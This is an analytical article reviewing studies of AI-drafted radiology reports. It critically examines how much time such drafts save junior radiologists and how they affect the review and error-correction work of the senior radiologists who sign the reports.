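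More complete drafts should leave a senior with fewer omissions to correct. They also contain more statements to verify, and some of the additions, such as a mention of a small kidney cyst, may make no difference to the patient. The seniors in this study only scored the reports, and nobody recorded how long they would have needed to review and sign them.

The drafting times show how much senior review time a hospital could add without spending more overall. If a senior minute costs twice as much as a junior minute, the juniors' saving on chest CT would cover up to 54 extra seconds of review per report. At the same cost ratio, the mid-level radiologists' saving on abdominal CT would cover only about 14 seconds, and settling a single doubtful statement about the liver could take longer than that.

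Astra mostly supplied abnormal findings, and the radiologists finished the reports with their own templates. This keeps the AI text short and easy to compare with the scan. But because the normal findings came from a template, a reviewer still can't be sure that anyone looked at each organ listed as normal. Several of the study's authors work for DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute.

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving, but from a much weaker test. Two radiologists with more than ten years of practice read ten chest and abdominal CT scans and reported their own times, which averaged 26.25 minutes per case without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. Both averages are far longer than the six to nine minutes that unaided drafting took in the Astra study, so the two sets of figures probably cover different work.

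The radiologists always read the scan unaided first. After a short distraction, they read the same scan again with the model's reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit. They already knew what the scan showed, so the second reading would have been quicker even without AI. The halved time therefore doesn't show how much time the model saves. Myronenko and colleagues, several of whom work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, acknowledge the problem and call the study preliminary.

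The questionnaire from that study is more useful. Both radiologists strongly agreed for every case that the AI output shortened the time they spent writing the report. They rated their agreement that it had identified a relevant finding they had missed at an average of only 2.6 out of 5, and said they had missed nothing. For careful readers with plenty of time, the benefit was faster writing. It is unknown whether this holds at the end of a long shift.

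### Differences from hospital work

Both of Hong's timing studies used public image collections, and the *Radiology* study's images dated from 2009 to 2017. Such images may not represent a hospital's current patients and equipment. The mix of cases can differ too. Eight of the ten scans in the NV-Reason-CT test were abnormal, whereas a department that screens healthy people sees mostly normal images, and drafts may save more time on those.

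These experiments largely leave out comparison with earlier scans, which is some of the slowest work in reporting. When Wang, Chen and colleagues prepared the training reports for Astra, they rewrote statements that compared the current scan with a previous one, because the model receives only the current scan. Its drafts therefore can't reliably show whether a nodule has grown.

Reports in a reader study are not used to treat patients, and the radiologist is not held responsible for a missed cancer. In practice, that responsibility could make the signing radiologist check more slowly, which would reduce the time saved. A long queue, which reader studies also lack, could make the radiologist check faster and increase the time saved.

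The lack of a second reviewer in these studies matters most for dual validation. An experiment could give seniors two sets of reports, one that juniors drafted alone and one that they drafted with AI, and record review time, edits and remaining errors. The Astra study came close to this. It produced both sets and had seniors score them blind, but it did not time the seniors as they corrected and signed the reports, which would have answered much of the question.

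### The systematic review of 101 studies

The wider literature does not fill these gaps. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies from radiology and related fields, based on a search up to May 2026. Sixty-six tested a model that produced reports on its own, and only 15 examined clinicians drafting with AI. Five were prospective or took place in real workflows. The reviewers rated none of the 101 studies at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate, 72 at high and 14 at serious risk.

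Eleven studies contributed evidence on workflow burden, the review's term for reporting time and editing. The reviewers judged the certainty of that evidence very low. They could not pool results for this or any other main outcome because no two studies measured the same thing in compatible ways. They list a knee MRI study by Xie and colleagues among those that assessed efficiency but give no times from it.

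Huang, Zhu and Ni contrast the eight-second saving on brain MRI with the longer editing times in Serapio's study to show that workflow effects are mixed. The two results do not really conflict, because the readers were doing different tasks. The brain MRI readers worked out diagnoses with or without help, while Serapio's readers corrected a finished impression in both conditions. An AI system could speed up the first task and slow down the second in the same hospital.

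The review also reports high or serious concern about how researchers handled failed or unusable reports in all 68 studies that the reviewers assessed as technical validations. A study that leaves out such cases will overstate the average time that drafts save. The reviewers excluded preprints, so their findings are of little use for judging the newest models.

The review's text gives the wrong count for one result from the large study by Hong, Ham and colleagues. Readers in that study rated AI reports as containing a false-positive finding (a commission error) in 11.3% of 8,580 ratings. The review's text gives the count as 1,527, but its summary table gives 971, and only 971 matches the percentage. The larger number is the count of missed findings in the radiologists' reports, so it was probably copied into the wrong place.

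With the corrected count, commission errors appeared in 11.3% of ratings for AI reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports. Omission errors appeared in 18.5% for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. If those rates carried over to a hospital, a senior radiologist reviewing 1,000 AI drafts would see about 16 more reports with an unsupported finding and about seven more with a missed finding than in 1,000 reports written by radiologists.

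## The prospective trial with junior and senior radiologists

Most reader studies of AI drafts leave out the second doctor, who reviews the report. Bai and colleagues included one in their trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. Junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals drafted reports on real patients with and without the system, and senior radiologists revised and finalised them. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing AI drafts in dual validation. But the researchers stopped timing when the junior radiologist finished, so they measured the quality of the drafts the seniors received and did not measure the work the seniors then did.

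### Two juniors for every patient

The trial enrolled 296 patients in Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Luoyang with suspected chest disease, such as pneumonia, tuberculosis or lung cancer. Twenty residents with one to three years' experience drafted the reports. A computer-generated sequence assigned ten of them to work with AI drafts and ten to work without them.

Two juniors, one from each group, independently drafted reports on each patient's radiograph. A senior reviewed and revised both drafts before the patient received a final report. No junior read the same radiograph twice, so memory could not produce the time saving, whereas it could in Hong's *Radiology* study.

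Patients were eligible only if they had a single frontal view and no earlier chest radiographs, so the juniors never had to judge whether a finding had grown. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a preprint of the work, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they also cut the share of normal radiographs to about 30%, from about half in their wider collection, to make the test harder. The preprint lists six junior radiologists, 297 patients and a different registration number, yet its average drafting times are within about a second of those in the journal article. The article does not explain the change.

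### What the juniors gained

| Outcome in the journal article | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Drafting time, three or more findings | 197.6 s | 165.1 s |
| Report quality (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement with the reference report (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Patients reported to have pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Junior radiologists who used AI finished 27 seconds (18.3%) sooner on average. In a further 50 patients who had both frontal and side views, they finished 33 seconds sooner.

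The article's 95% confidence interval for the main result, 19.2 to 34.8 seconds, is probably too narrow. The calculation treats each patient as independent evidence, but the times came from only 20 radiologists, and radiologists differ in speed. Suppose the juniors' average times had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 seconds. Randomly splitting 20 such juniors into two groups would typically produce a gap of about 9 seconds even if AI had no effect. The margin of error around the 27-second result would then be about 20 seconds instead of 8. The drafts very likely saved time, but the amount is less certain than reported.

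Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience scored the reports. The quality scores rose by a quarter of a point, and their standard deviation fell from 0.80 to 0.50. When the same experts chose between the two juniors' reports, a majority preferred the AI-assisted one in 54.3% of cases. With 296 cases, chance could easily move that figure by five or six percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split.

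These results are consistent if the AI improved some weak reports but made little difference to typical ones. That would help seniors, who presumably spend the most time correcting weak reports. The juniors' contribution also mattered. A majority preferred the unedited AI report to the unassisted junior's in only 30.4% of cases.

The agreement score adapts RADPEER, a scheme from the American College of Radiology in which radiologists grade each other's readings. In the version that Bai and colleagues set out in the preprint's supplement, 5 means complete agreement with the reference, 4 an understandable miss of no clinical importance, 3 an understandable miss that matters clinically, 2 a discrepancy of no clinical importance, and 1 a discrepancy that matters clinically. A missed subtle cancer (3) could therefore score higher than a harmless discrepancy (2), so the average score is a poor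 guide to how dangerous the errors are.

The reference for these scores was the report the hospital released after a senior's review. The scores are partly circular because the senior may have kept findings from a junior's draft, including wrong ones. If seniors relied more on the AI-assisted drafts, agreement would rise even if diagnosis did not improve.

### More pneumonia

The juniors with AI reported pneumonia in about 48 more of the 296 patients than the juniors without it, although both groups saw the same radiographs. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI gave juniors the confidence to turn vague observations into firm diagnoses, for example by changing "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". The AI saved the senior from having to add any extra diagnoses that were right, but the senior had to notice and delete any that were wrong.

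The preprint's table of patient characteristics lists pneumonia in 129 of 297 patients (43.4%) but doesn't state who made the diagnosis. In that version, juniors reported pneumonia in 55.2% of patients when they used AI and 36.4% when they didn't. If the 129 diagnoses came from the seniors' final reports, then seniors removed pneumonia from at least 35 AI-assisted drafts and would have had to add it to at least 21 unassisted ones. That would mean juniors underreported pneumonia without AI and overreported it by a somewhat larger margin with AI.

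A senior may be able to fix a pneumonia reported in error more quickly than a missed one, because the draft gives a location to check. This is only true if the senior does check, and a firm diagnosis gives less reason to check than one the junior has described as "possible".

The preprint's supplement also contains one complete example, which Bai and colleagues present as a case where AI made a junior more accurate. The junior without AI described clear lungs. The AI draft reported bronchitis "with minor inflammatory changes in both lungs" and a tortuous (winding) aorta with calcification. The junior with AI kept all these findings, and the few differences in wording may come from translation into English. The released report included the bronchitis and the winding aorta, but not the inflammatory changes or the calcification.

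In this case the AI helped the junior catch bronchitis, which the senior agreed with, but it also added two statements that the senior rejected. A senior would have had to add the bronchitis to the unassisted draft, or consider and delete the two statements in the AI-assisted one, and nobody recorded which took longer.

### The claim about senior radiologists

Bai and colleagues write that AI assistance "may reduce the need for report modifications by senior physicians" and speed up their review. Both effects should be treated as possibilities, because the trial's listed outcomes include neither the time senior physicians spend on review nor the number of edits they make.

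The agreement scores give the claim some indirect support. Average agreement was 4.30 out of 5 for the AI-assisted drafts, up from 4.14, so they were somewhat closer to the released text. But an average of 4.14 could mean that 22% of ratings were below 5, if all of those were 1, or that 86% were, if all of those were 4. For the AI-assisted drafts, the range is 18% to 70%. Because the ranges overlap, the number of reports that seniors changed could have gone up or down.

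Even if the trial had timed the seniors' reviews, the total would not have shown how long either draft took to review on its own, because the seniors had two drafts for each patient instead of the usual one. A senior with two drafts can also start from the better one and treat any disagreement as a warning. If one junior reported pneumonia and the other did not, the senior knew what to look at. This probably protected the patients in the trial, but a hospital that adopts the system would lose that protection, since nobody there would write the second, unassisted report.

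### Attendings who edited AI drafts

Two simulated studies did time the senior radiologist. *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model CheXOne with five residents and six attendings. The residents wrote 20 reports from scratch and edited 20 AI drafts. The attendings edited 20 drafts by residents and 20 by the AI, without knowing which was which. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) used much the same design to test an older model, CheXagent, with four residents and four attendings.

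| Average time per chest radiograph | CheXagent (2024) | CheXOne (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resident writes from scratch | 156.4 s | 178.6 s |
| Resident edits an AI draft | 99.9 s | 64.9 s |
| Attending edits a resident's draft | 83.0 s | 61.2 s |
| Attending edits an AI draft | 79.7 s | 68.3 s |

Neither study found a statistically significant difference in the attendings' times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the time residents saved did not create more work for attendings. Their experiment can't show this, because the attendings edited AI drafts directly and never saw the reports that residents had produced with AI. The same is true of the CheXagent study, as Chen and colleagues state in a footnote. Both studies compare drafts written by AI with drafts written by residents. In dual validation with AI, the senior receives an AI draft that a resident has already reviewed. This might be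 easier to review than either kind of draft, or harder if the resident approves the AI's text without checking it.

The finding of no significant difference is also weak evidence that the two conditions take equal time. Six attendings each reviewed 20 reports of each kind, for 120 reviews per condition. With the spread of times that Zhang and colleagues report, the margin of error on the seven-second difference is roughly 12 seconds, so the data are consistent with anything from a saving of about 4 seconds per report to a loss of almost 19.

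The attendings' reasons for editing were similar for both kinds of draft. They left 25% of CheXOne's drafts and 30% of the residents' drafts unchanged. They corrected the content, such as a missed finding or a wrong severity, in 47% of the AI drafts and 45% of the residents'. In the rest, they changed only the style. The attendings found the AI's thorough coverage useful for interpreting the image. However, the model tended to describe changes since an earlier scan even when it was given only one scan, which made its drafts slightly less helpful for writing.

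In blind comparisons, the attendings preferred the resident's draft in 45% of cases and the AI's in 30%, and rated the two equal in 25%. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as the AI being comparable or better in 55% of cases. Counting ties the same way, the residents were comparable or better in 70%.

The residents in both studies probably saved more time than residents at most hospitals would, because those in the studies typed their reports instead of dictating them. Typing makes writing from scratch slower, so a ready-made draft saves more time. Typing affected the attendings' times less, since they edited an existing text in both conditions.

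### How much seniors change without AI

A hospital can only tell whether AI reduces senior radiologists' edits if it knows how many they made before AI was introduced. The published figures differ widely. At Basel, Vosshenrich's team found an average of 0.2 changed words per radiograph report. In the CheXOne study, attendings changed 70% of the residents' chest radiograph reports in some way and corrected the content of 45%.

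Much of the gap must come from how the doctors worked. Basel's residents had already discussed each case with an attending, whereas the residents in the CheXOne study worked alone on images from a public collection. The attendings in the CheXOne study also knew they would be asked why they had edited each report, which may have encouraged editing. The baseline also depends on experience and the type of scan. For example, the CT and MRI reports by Atsukawa's first-year residents in Japan often needed missing findings added.

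AI drafts could therefore reduce edits far more at a hospital where juniors draft alone than at one like Basel. The three hospitals in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial could fall anywhere between the two.

It is also hard to decide which edits matter. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) used GPT-4o to find meaningful differences between residents' drafts and attendings' final versions. In one breast imaging report, the resident had written that a suspicious area was "less conspicuous" on further views, and the attending had written that it "effaces", meaning it disappears. GPT-4o marked the two as inconsistent, but the human assessment was that radiologists often use such terms interchangeably. An automatic count of edits would have recorded a correction, possibly an important one. A study of seniors' edits therefore needs radiologists to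 sort at least a sample of them.

### Ninety minutes a day

Bai and colleagues estimate that a radiologist in a large Chinese centre who did nothing else could read about 200 chest radiographs in a day. Saving 27 seconds on each with the AI would save that person 90 minutes, with a range of 64 to 116 minutes based on the article's confidence interval. But the 27-second saving was measured in patients with no earlier images and an unusually low share of normal radiographs. An ordinary day's list has more normal radiographs, which may be faster to approve, and more follow-up images, where a draft that ignores the earlier image may save little time.

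The estimate also counts only the junior's day. If the senior needed 27 more seconds for each of those 200 reports, the department would gain nothing in total working time. It would have moved an hour and a half from a junior to a senior. Since a senior's time costs more, the gain disappears sooner than that:

| Cost of a senior minute, in junior minutes | Extra review time that cancels the saving |
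|---|---|
| 1 | 27 s |
| 2 | 13.5 s |
| 3 | 9 s |

The attendings in the CheXOne study spent about a minute on each report, so a slowdown of 10 seconds would be about a sixth of their review time. Few would notice it on a single report, but it would add up to 33 minutes over 200 reports. If the AI-assisted drafts were instead better and saved the attending 10 seconds each, the true benefit would be over two hours a day, more than the published estimate.

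### A trial that would measure the senior's work

Two registered studies may add evidence. DataLookout's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* describes a trial, listed as recruiting, in which board-certified radiologists edit AI drafts themselves, so it will not test the handover from junior to senior. According to DataLookout, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital is comparing the time and quality of chest CT reports before and after several hospitals adopted an AI tool, and expects to finish in December 2026. How useful that study is here will depend on whether the researchers separate the drafting doctor's time from the reviewing doctor's.

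The trial would be simple. Juniors would draft reports as usual, but a computer would decide at random, for each radiograph, whether the junior saw an AI draft. Each report would then go to one senior. The software would record how long the senior actively worked on it and save both the submitted and the signed versions. Radiologists who did not know whether the junior had seen an AI draft would sort the edits into corrections and style changes. The trial should include the usual share of normal radiographs and follow-up scans.

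The number of reports depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Ten seconds is a sensible choice, since a loss of about that size could cancel the junior's saving. The standard deviation of review times would probably be about 45 seconds, midway between the 40 and 50 seconds that the attendings showed in the CheXOne study. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

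reports per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 45² / 10² ≈ 318

This assumes that every review is independent, which would be wrong if some seniors used only AI-assisted drafts and others only unassisted ones, because reviews by the same person resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05 and each senior reviews 32 reports, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55, to about 811 reports per group, or 26 seniors in each. Ten seniors per group would not be enough however many reports they read, because their reviews would provide at most as much information as 10/0.05 = 200 independent ones.

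Having every senior review both kinds of report would be far more efficient, because slow and fast readers would then count equally on both sides of the comparison. Ten seniors reviewing 32 reports of each kind would be just about enough if AI affected them all alike. It probably would not, since one of the five readers in Hong's study slowed down even though the average time fell. If the effect varied between seniors with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 20 seniors would need to review 32 reports of each kind, or 1,280 reports in all, which is a modest amount of work for a large hospital.

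Independent radiologists would also have to count the errors left in the signed reports. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in the share of signed reports with errors would take about 1,770 reports of each kind, and more after allowing for similarities between reviews by the same senior.

Planting errors in reports is an easier way to test how carefully seniors check. About 95 planted errors in each kind of report would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that seniors catch, with the same caveat about reviews by one person. The researchers would have to use archived radiographs for this part, because a planted error that a senior missed could otherwise affect a patient's care.

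## Hospitals where one radiologist checks the draft and signs

When one radiologist does the whole report, the person who signs both saves time by using an AI draft and spends time checking it. Studies of these hospitals therefore come closer to measuring sign-off time than a trial that stops timing when a junior submits a draft. But any saving they measure includes time saved on dictation, which a senior in dual validation never has to do.

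### Northwestern's radiographs

At Northwestern Medicine, the AI system starts work as soon as the technologist finishes taking the images. It receives them with the reason for the examination and the most recent previous radiograph of the same body part, which allows it to describe change. It usually completes a draft in three seconds. The radiologist then calls up, by hand or by voice, a template containing the draft. Only attendings may use the tool, according to the supplement to the paper by Huang and colleagues, and they must attest that they interpreted the images independently.

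The timing analysis covers 23,960 radiographs, half of them reported with a draft. For each radiologist who used at least ten drafts, Huang and colleagues compared the radiographs reported with a draft to an equal number of chest and non-chest radiographs that the same person had reported just before first using the tool. Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds (margin of error 21.5), from 189.2 to 159.8. Over the same period, the average for a control group of radiologists without drafts rose from 184 to 194 seconds, so a department-wide speedup can't explain the gain.

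A bigger problem is that radiologists chose when to use a draft. The earlier radiographs were consecutive, so they included the difficult ones, but the later set included only those for which the radiologist called up the template, possibly after looking at the image. If 70% of radiographs take 120 seconds to report and the rest take 300, the average is 174 seconds. A radiologist who used drafts only for the easy ones would average 120 seconds with them, an apparent saving of 54 seconds, even if the drafts had no effect on speed. The control group can't correct for this because it shows only whether reporting changed over time. The minimum of ten drafts also excludes anyone who tried the tool a few times and gave up.

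The supplement lists average times for each of the 22 radiologists. Fifteen became faster with drafts and seven became slower. Weighting each person's change by the number of reports shows where the saved time came from:

| Radiologists | Reports with a draft | Average time saved per report |
|---|---|---|
| The one who saved the most time in total | 2,993 | 59 s |
| Eight others with more than 150 reports each | 8,165 | 0.4 s |
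| Thirteen with fewer than 150 reports each | 822 | 51 s |

One radiologist, whose time on chest radiographs fell from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds, accounts for about four-fifths of all the time saved. The eight other frequent users together saved almost nothing.

The average saving across all 11,980 reports was about 19 seconds, consistent with the paper's estimate of just over 63 hours saved in total. The headline saving of 29.4 seconds is larger, probably because the statistical model gives infrequent users more weight than their share of the reports. It is close to the unweighted average of the 22 radiologists' savings, 28.5 seconds. Three radiologists who used only 215 drafts between them account for three-quarters of that average. The median radiologist saved about nine seconds.

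Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis 22 times, leaving out a different radiologist each time, and the saving remained statistically significant. The average effect on radiologists was therefore not due to one person. But most of the hours saved came from one person, which matters to a department because its workload depends on total hours.

The infrequent users may have saved more time because they picked suitable cases. Eight of the 13 used drafts only for non-chest radiographs, which generally took longer to report. One of them averaged 15 minutes per radiograph before the drafts and almost 12 with them, so the recorded times must sometimes include time the radiologist spent on something else.

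It is harder to say why one frequent user gained so much. To keep the format uniform, the developers gave the system the same radiologist's name for every chest draft, so the drafts may resemble that person's reports. Anyone who already wrote in a similar way would have had little to change. Documentation took about 1.2 seconds longer for every extra word edited, while a score for how far the edits altered the clinical content had no significant link with time. Radiologists may therefore have spent much of their editing time on phrasing.

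The radiologists' edits amounted to 31% of the words in the draft for the median chest report and 63% for the median non-chest report, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the two types. A draft with the right headings and some of the routine sentences can apparently be useful even when the radiologist rewrites more than half of it, although the choice of cases could also explain this result.

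In the Northwestern data, neither years of practice nor the share of earlier reports that a radiologist had prepared with a resident predicted documentation time with an AI draft. The data therefore don't support the expectation that seniors who are used to correcting residents handle AI drafts faster, though with only 22 radiologists, the study could have missed a modest advantage.

### What the signed reports contained

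Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the signed reports, half of them written with an AI draft. They interpreted the images first and then scored the report, without knowing whether AI had contributed. Accuracy scores did not differ significantly between reports written with and without a draft, and the reviewers rated the wording of chest reports slightly higher when the radiologist had used one. Radiologists added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports with drafts (0.14%) and 16 of those without (0.13%).

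In a separate part of the study, software searched the drafts of 97,651 radiographs over eleven weeks for signs of an unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can become life-threatening. Doctors did not see its alerts. Radiologists' signed reports contained 33 cases urgent enough to call the patient's doctors about, and the software flagged 24. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, and the draft had reported no significant pneumothorax.

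In those eight cases, the signing radiologist would have had to contradict a reassuring sentence about a faint abnormality. The true number of omissions may be higher. The count used the signed reports as the reference, so it excludes any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

Fast drafts can also help when a preliminary reading misses a finding. One patient at Northwestern went home from the emergency department after a preliminary interpretation missed a large pneumothorax, and returned six hours later, after an attending had reviewed the image. The software had flagged that radiograph. Its alerts were ready in a median of 24 seconds, whereas radiologists took a median of about 24 minutes to notify the patient's doctors.

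### The follow-up on CT

The same group then extended the system to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previewed the results for that year's RSNA meeting. The study included 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, the abdomen and pelvis, or the chest. The researchers compared scans reported using drafts between January and mid-April 2025 with a random sample that the same radiologists had reported just beforehand. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, and the rate of addenda did not change.

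If the 5.7 minutes saved was nearly a quarter of the reporting time, a report took about 24 minutes without a draft. Unaided radiologists in the Astra reader study needed six to nine minutes. At 24 minutes each, a radiologist could report only 20 scans in an eight-hour day, so the recorded time probably includes phone calls, other patients and studies left open on the screen. Recorded times are long outside Northwestern too. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective study of a lung-nodule tool that cut median reporting time by more than three minutes, or nearly 15%, which implies a starting time of over 20 minutes.

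Interruptions make the estimate of time saved on CT less precise and harder to convert into working hours, but they don't invalidate it. Radiologists again chose whether to use the drafts, and they have more reason to be selective with CT because checking a long report against hundreds of images takes longer than checking a report against a single radiograph.

Northwestern University's press release *New AI Transforms Radiology With Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) reports gains of up to 40% for some radiologists and up to 80% in unpublished follow-on work. The 40% figure matches the gain of the radiologist who accounted for most of the hours saved on radiographs. The press release omits the seven radiologists who became slower, and the average gain Carey reports for CT is far below 80%.

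### Thirty-two seconds in Singapore

In August 2026, Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported a much larger time saving. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years' experience wrote reports on 1,054 chest radiographs, first without AI and later with it. The median time from opening a radiograph to finalising the report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds.

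The radiologists edited a simpler draft than Northwestern's. A detection tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, looked for ten types of abnormality. A second program, Augmento, showed each suspected finding as a tag with a probability and a coloured map of its location. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and Augmento put the accepted findings into a structured report, to which the radiologist could add free text. Checking a tag is probably quicker than checking a paragraph, because the radiologist only has to decide whether a finding is present at a marked location.

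Several features of the design could have inflated the saving. Every radiologist worked first without AI and then with it, after a four-week break and a month to get used to the system. They read the same radiographs both times, and although few would remember an ordinary image after four weeks, some might remember a striking one. More seriously, the first session was live clinical work, but by the second each patient already had a report, so the radiologists had less reason to hesitate before signing.

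Two different computer systems recorded the times. The median unaided time was exactly two minutes for normal, non-urgent and urgent radiographs alike, and it did not vary with the number of findings. The hospital's image system therefore probably recorded whole minutes, whereas Augmento recorded seconds. If so, a recorded two minutes could mean anything between one and three, and the true saving could be between about half and four-fifths, which is large in either case.

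The AI-assisted session also introduced triage, which put urgent radiographs at the top of the list and normal ones at the bottom. Triage alone could speed up reporting, because radiologists near the end of the list see a run of radiographs the software has already labelled normal and may read faster, expecting to find nothing. Since the hospital introduced triage and drafting together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

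The turnaround figures are even less informative. The average time from the start of a reporting session to a final report fell from 876 minutes to 82. But 876 minutes is over 14 hours, longer than a normal working day, so the unaided average must include time when nobody was reading.

Faster reporting can't explain most of the reported 794-minute drop in turnaround. If the eight radiologists shared the work equally, each read about 132 radiographs, and an average radiograph had 66 ahead of it. Saving three minutes on each of those would shorten its wait by about 200 minutes, a quarter of the drop. Triage can't account for the rest, because moving one patient up the list moves others down, and turnaround also fell by about 90% for normal radiographs, which triage put last. The two sessions must have differed in how the radiologists' time was organised.

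The two chest radiologists gained the most from the drafts. Their median time fell to 25 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for the four radiologists who specialised in the brain, bones and muscles, or interventional procedures. This fits the idea that people who know a type of image well can check a draft of it quickly. A senior chest radiologist may therefore find such drafts easier to review than a junior or general radiologist would, but two people are too few to establish this.

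### Findings removed and findings added

The radiologists at Changi removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of the radiographs and added a finding to only 3.1%. The researchers interpret both figures as signs of continued vigilance. The removals show that the radiologists did not accept every AI finding. But the program required them to make a decision on each tag, whereas they had to notice any missing finding without a prompt.

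The 3.1% includes only the omissions that radiologists caught, which affected 33 of the 1,054 radiographs. The researchers did not assess accuracy, so it is unclear from the published figures how many omissions the radiologists missed. They may have caught every one, but if the tool overlooked findings on 100 radiographs, they caught a third, and 67 final reports lacked a finding.

Some removals may also have been mistakes. The radiologists disagreed with the tool about nodules on 230 radiographs. They added findings to only 33 radiographs in total, so on at least 197 of the 230 they must have deleted a nodule that the tool had reported. Most of these were probably false alarms, such as a nipple or a crossing blood vessel. A few could have been early cancers, but the study did not check them against CT or biopsy results.

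The study's data would allow a better test, because the same radiologists had reported the same radiographs without AI. Researchers could look for findings that appear in the unaided report but are missing from the AI-assisted one. Some would be missing only because radiologists are not perfectly consistent. But if findings were missing much more often when the tool had failed to flag them, the radiologists were probably searching less carefully with a draft in front of them. Deliberately putting errors in the drafts would test this more directly.

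The ten types of abnormality do not include fractures or the position of tubes, so a radiograph that the tool labels normal may still show something important. The median of 12 seconds for normal radiographs may be enough for an experienced radiologist to look over one image, but it leaves little time to search for findings the draft does not mention.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the RSNA, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can also slow the work down, because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. At Changi, this sorting evidently took little time compared with the time saved on writing, but it could cancel the gain in departments where reports already take less time to write.

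### Normal and complex radiographs

That seems to have happened in the prospective study of 18,680 chest radiographs described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Eleven radiologists in South Korea worked with and without a commercial detection tool. The review judged it one of only three studies, out of 21, with a low risk of bias. Their results can be set beside the Changi medians:

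| Radiographs | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi, no findings | 2 min | 14 s | 88% |
| Changi, one finding | 2 min | 45 s | 63% |
| Changi, two findings | 2 min | 62 s | 48% |
| Changi, three or more | 2 min | 68 s | 43% |
| South Korea, AI found nothing | 13.1 s | 10.8 s | 18% |
| South Korea, AI found something | 18.4 s | 18.6 s | None |

The two hospitals' times for normal radiographs are similar with AI. Their times without AI differ more, probably because the Changi times included writing and finalising the report, while the Korean study measured reading time. If so, the Changi drafts removed nearly all the writing from a normal report and left little more than the time needed to look at the image. The Korean tool did not write the report, so it could save time only by helping the radiologist read the image faster.

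The decline in time saved at Changi as findings accumulate is less certain than it appears, because times without AI were recorded too coarsely to show whether complex radiographs took longer. Suppose that, without AI, a normal radiograph actually took 1.5 minutes and one with three findings took 2.5. Both might be recorded as two minutes. The actual saving would then be about 76 seconds for the normal radiograph and 82 for the complex one, although the percentage saving would still be much higher for the normal one.

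In South Korea, the average time per radiograph fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds, which implies that the tool found nothing on about 68% of them. If only 30% were normal, as in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, and the times for normal and abnormal radiographs stayed the same, the average saving would shrink from 1.5 seconds to about half a second. Even 1.5 seconds per radiograph saves only five minutes over 200 radiographs.

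Full-text drafts may save time even on complex images. Huang and colleagues found time savings at Northwestern across a wide range of abnormalities, and a third of the radiographs came from intensive care, where a report has to list several tubes and lines. The juniors in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial also saved slightly more time than average on patients with three or more findings. A complex image gives the radiologist more to write as well as more to check, so a good draft can still save time. A detection tool provides less of the text and saves the most time when it helps the radiologist quickly conclude that nothing is wrong.

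Seniors have little text to edit in normal reports, so a department that wants to save a lot of time on those reports is in effect asking seniors to spend less time looking at the image.

Bone density scans are an exception because their drafts can follow fixed rules and are easy to check. A DEXA scanner measures density at the hip or spine and converts it into a T-score, which compares the patient with a healthy young adult. A score of −2.5 or lower indicates osteoporosis, and one between −1 and −2.5 indicates low bone mass. A simple program can turn the scores into a report without a language model. The reviewer confirms that the text matches the numbers and that the measurement is sound, since a collapsed or arthritic vertebra can make bone seem denser than it is. Bone density reports were already the quickest to review at West China Hospital, so there is little review time left to save.

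### Errors in reports written with First Read

Aidoc's First Read interprets images and drafts the report. In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the system a Breakthrough Device Designation. On 30 November, the company released preliminary results on the errors left in signed reports from more than 20,000 CT and chest radiograph cases, published in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones radiologists had written with First Read.

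| Reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest radiographs | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 radiograph reports. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If the 20,000 cases were divided equally between the four groups, the CT difference would be more than five times its standard error and the radiograph difference almost four times.

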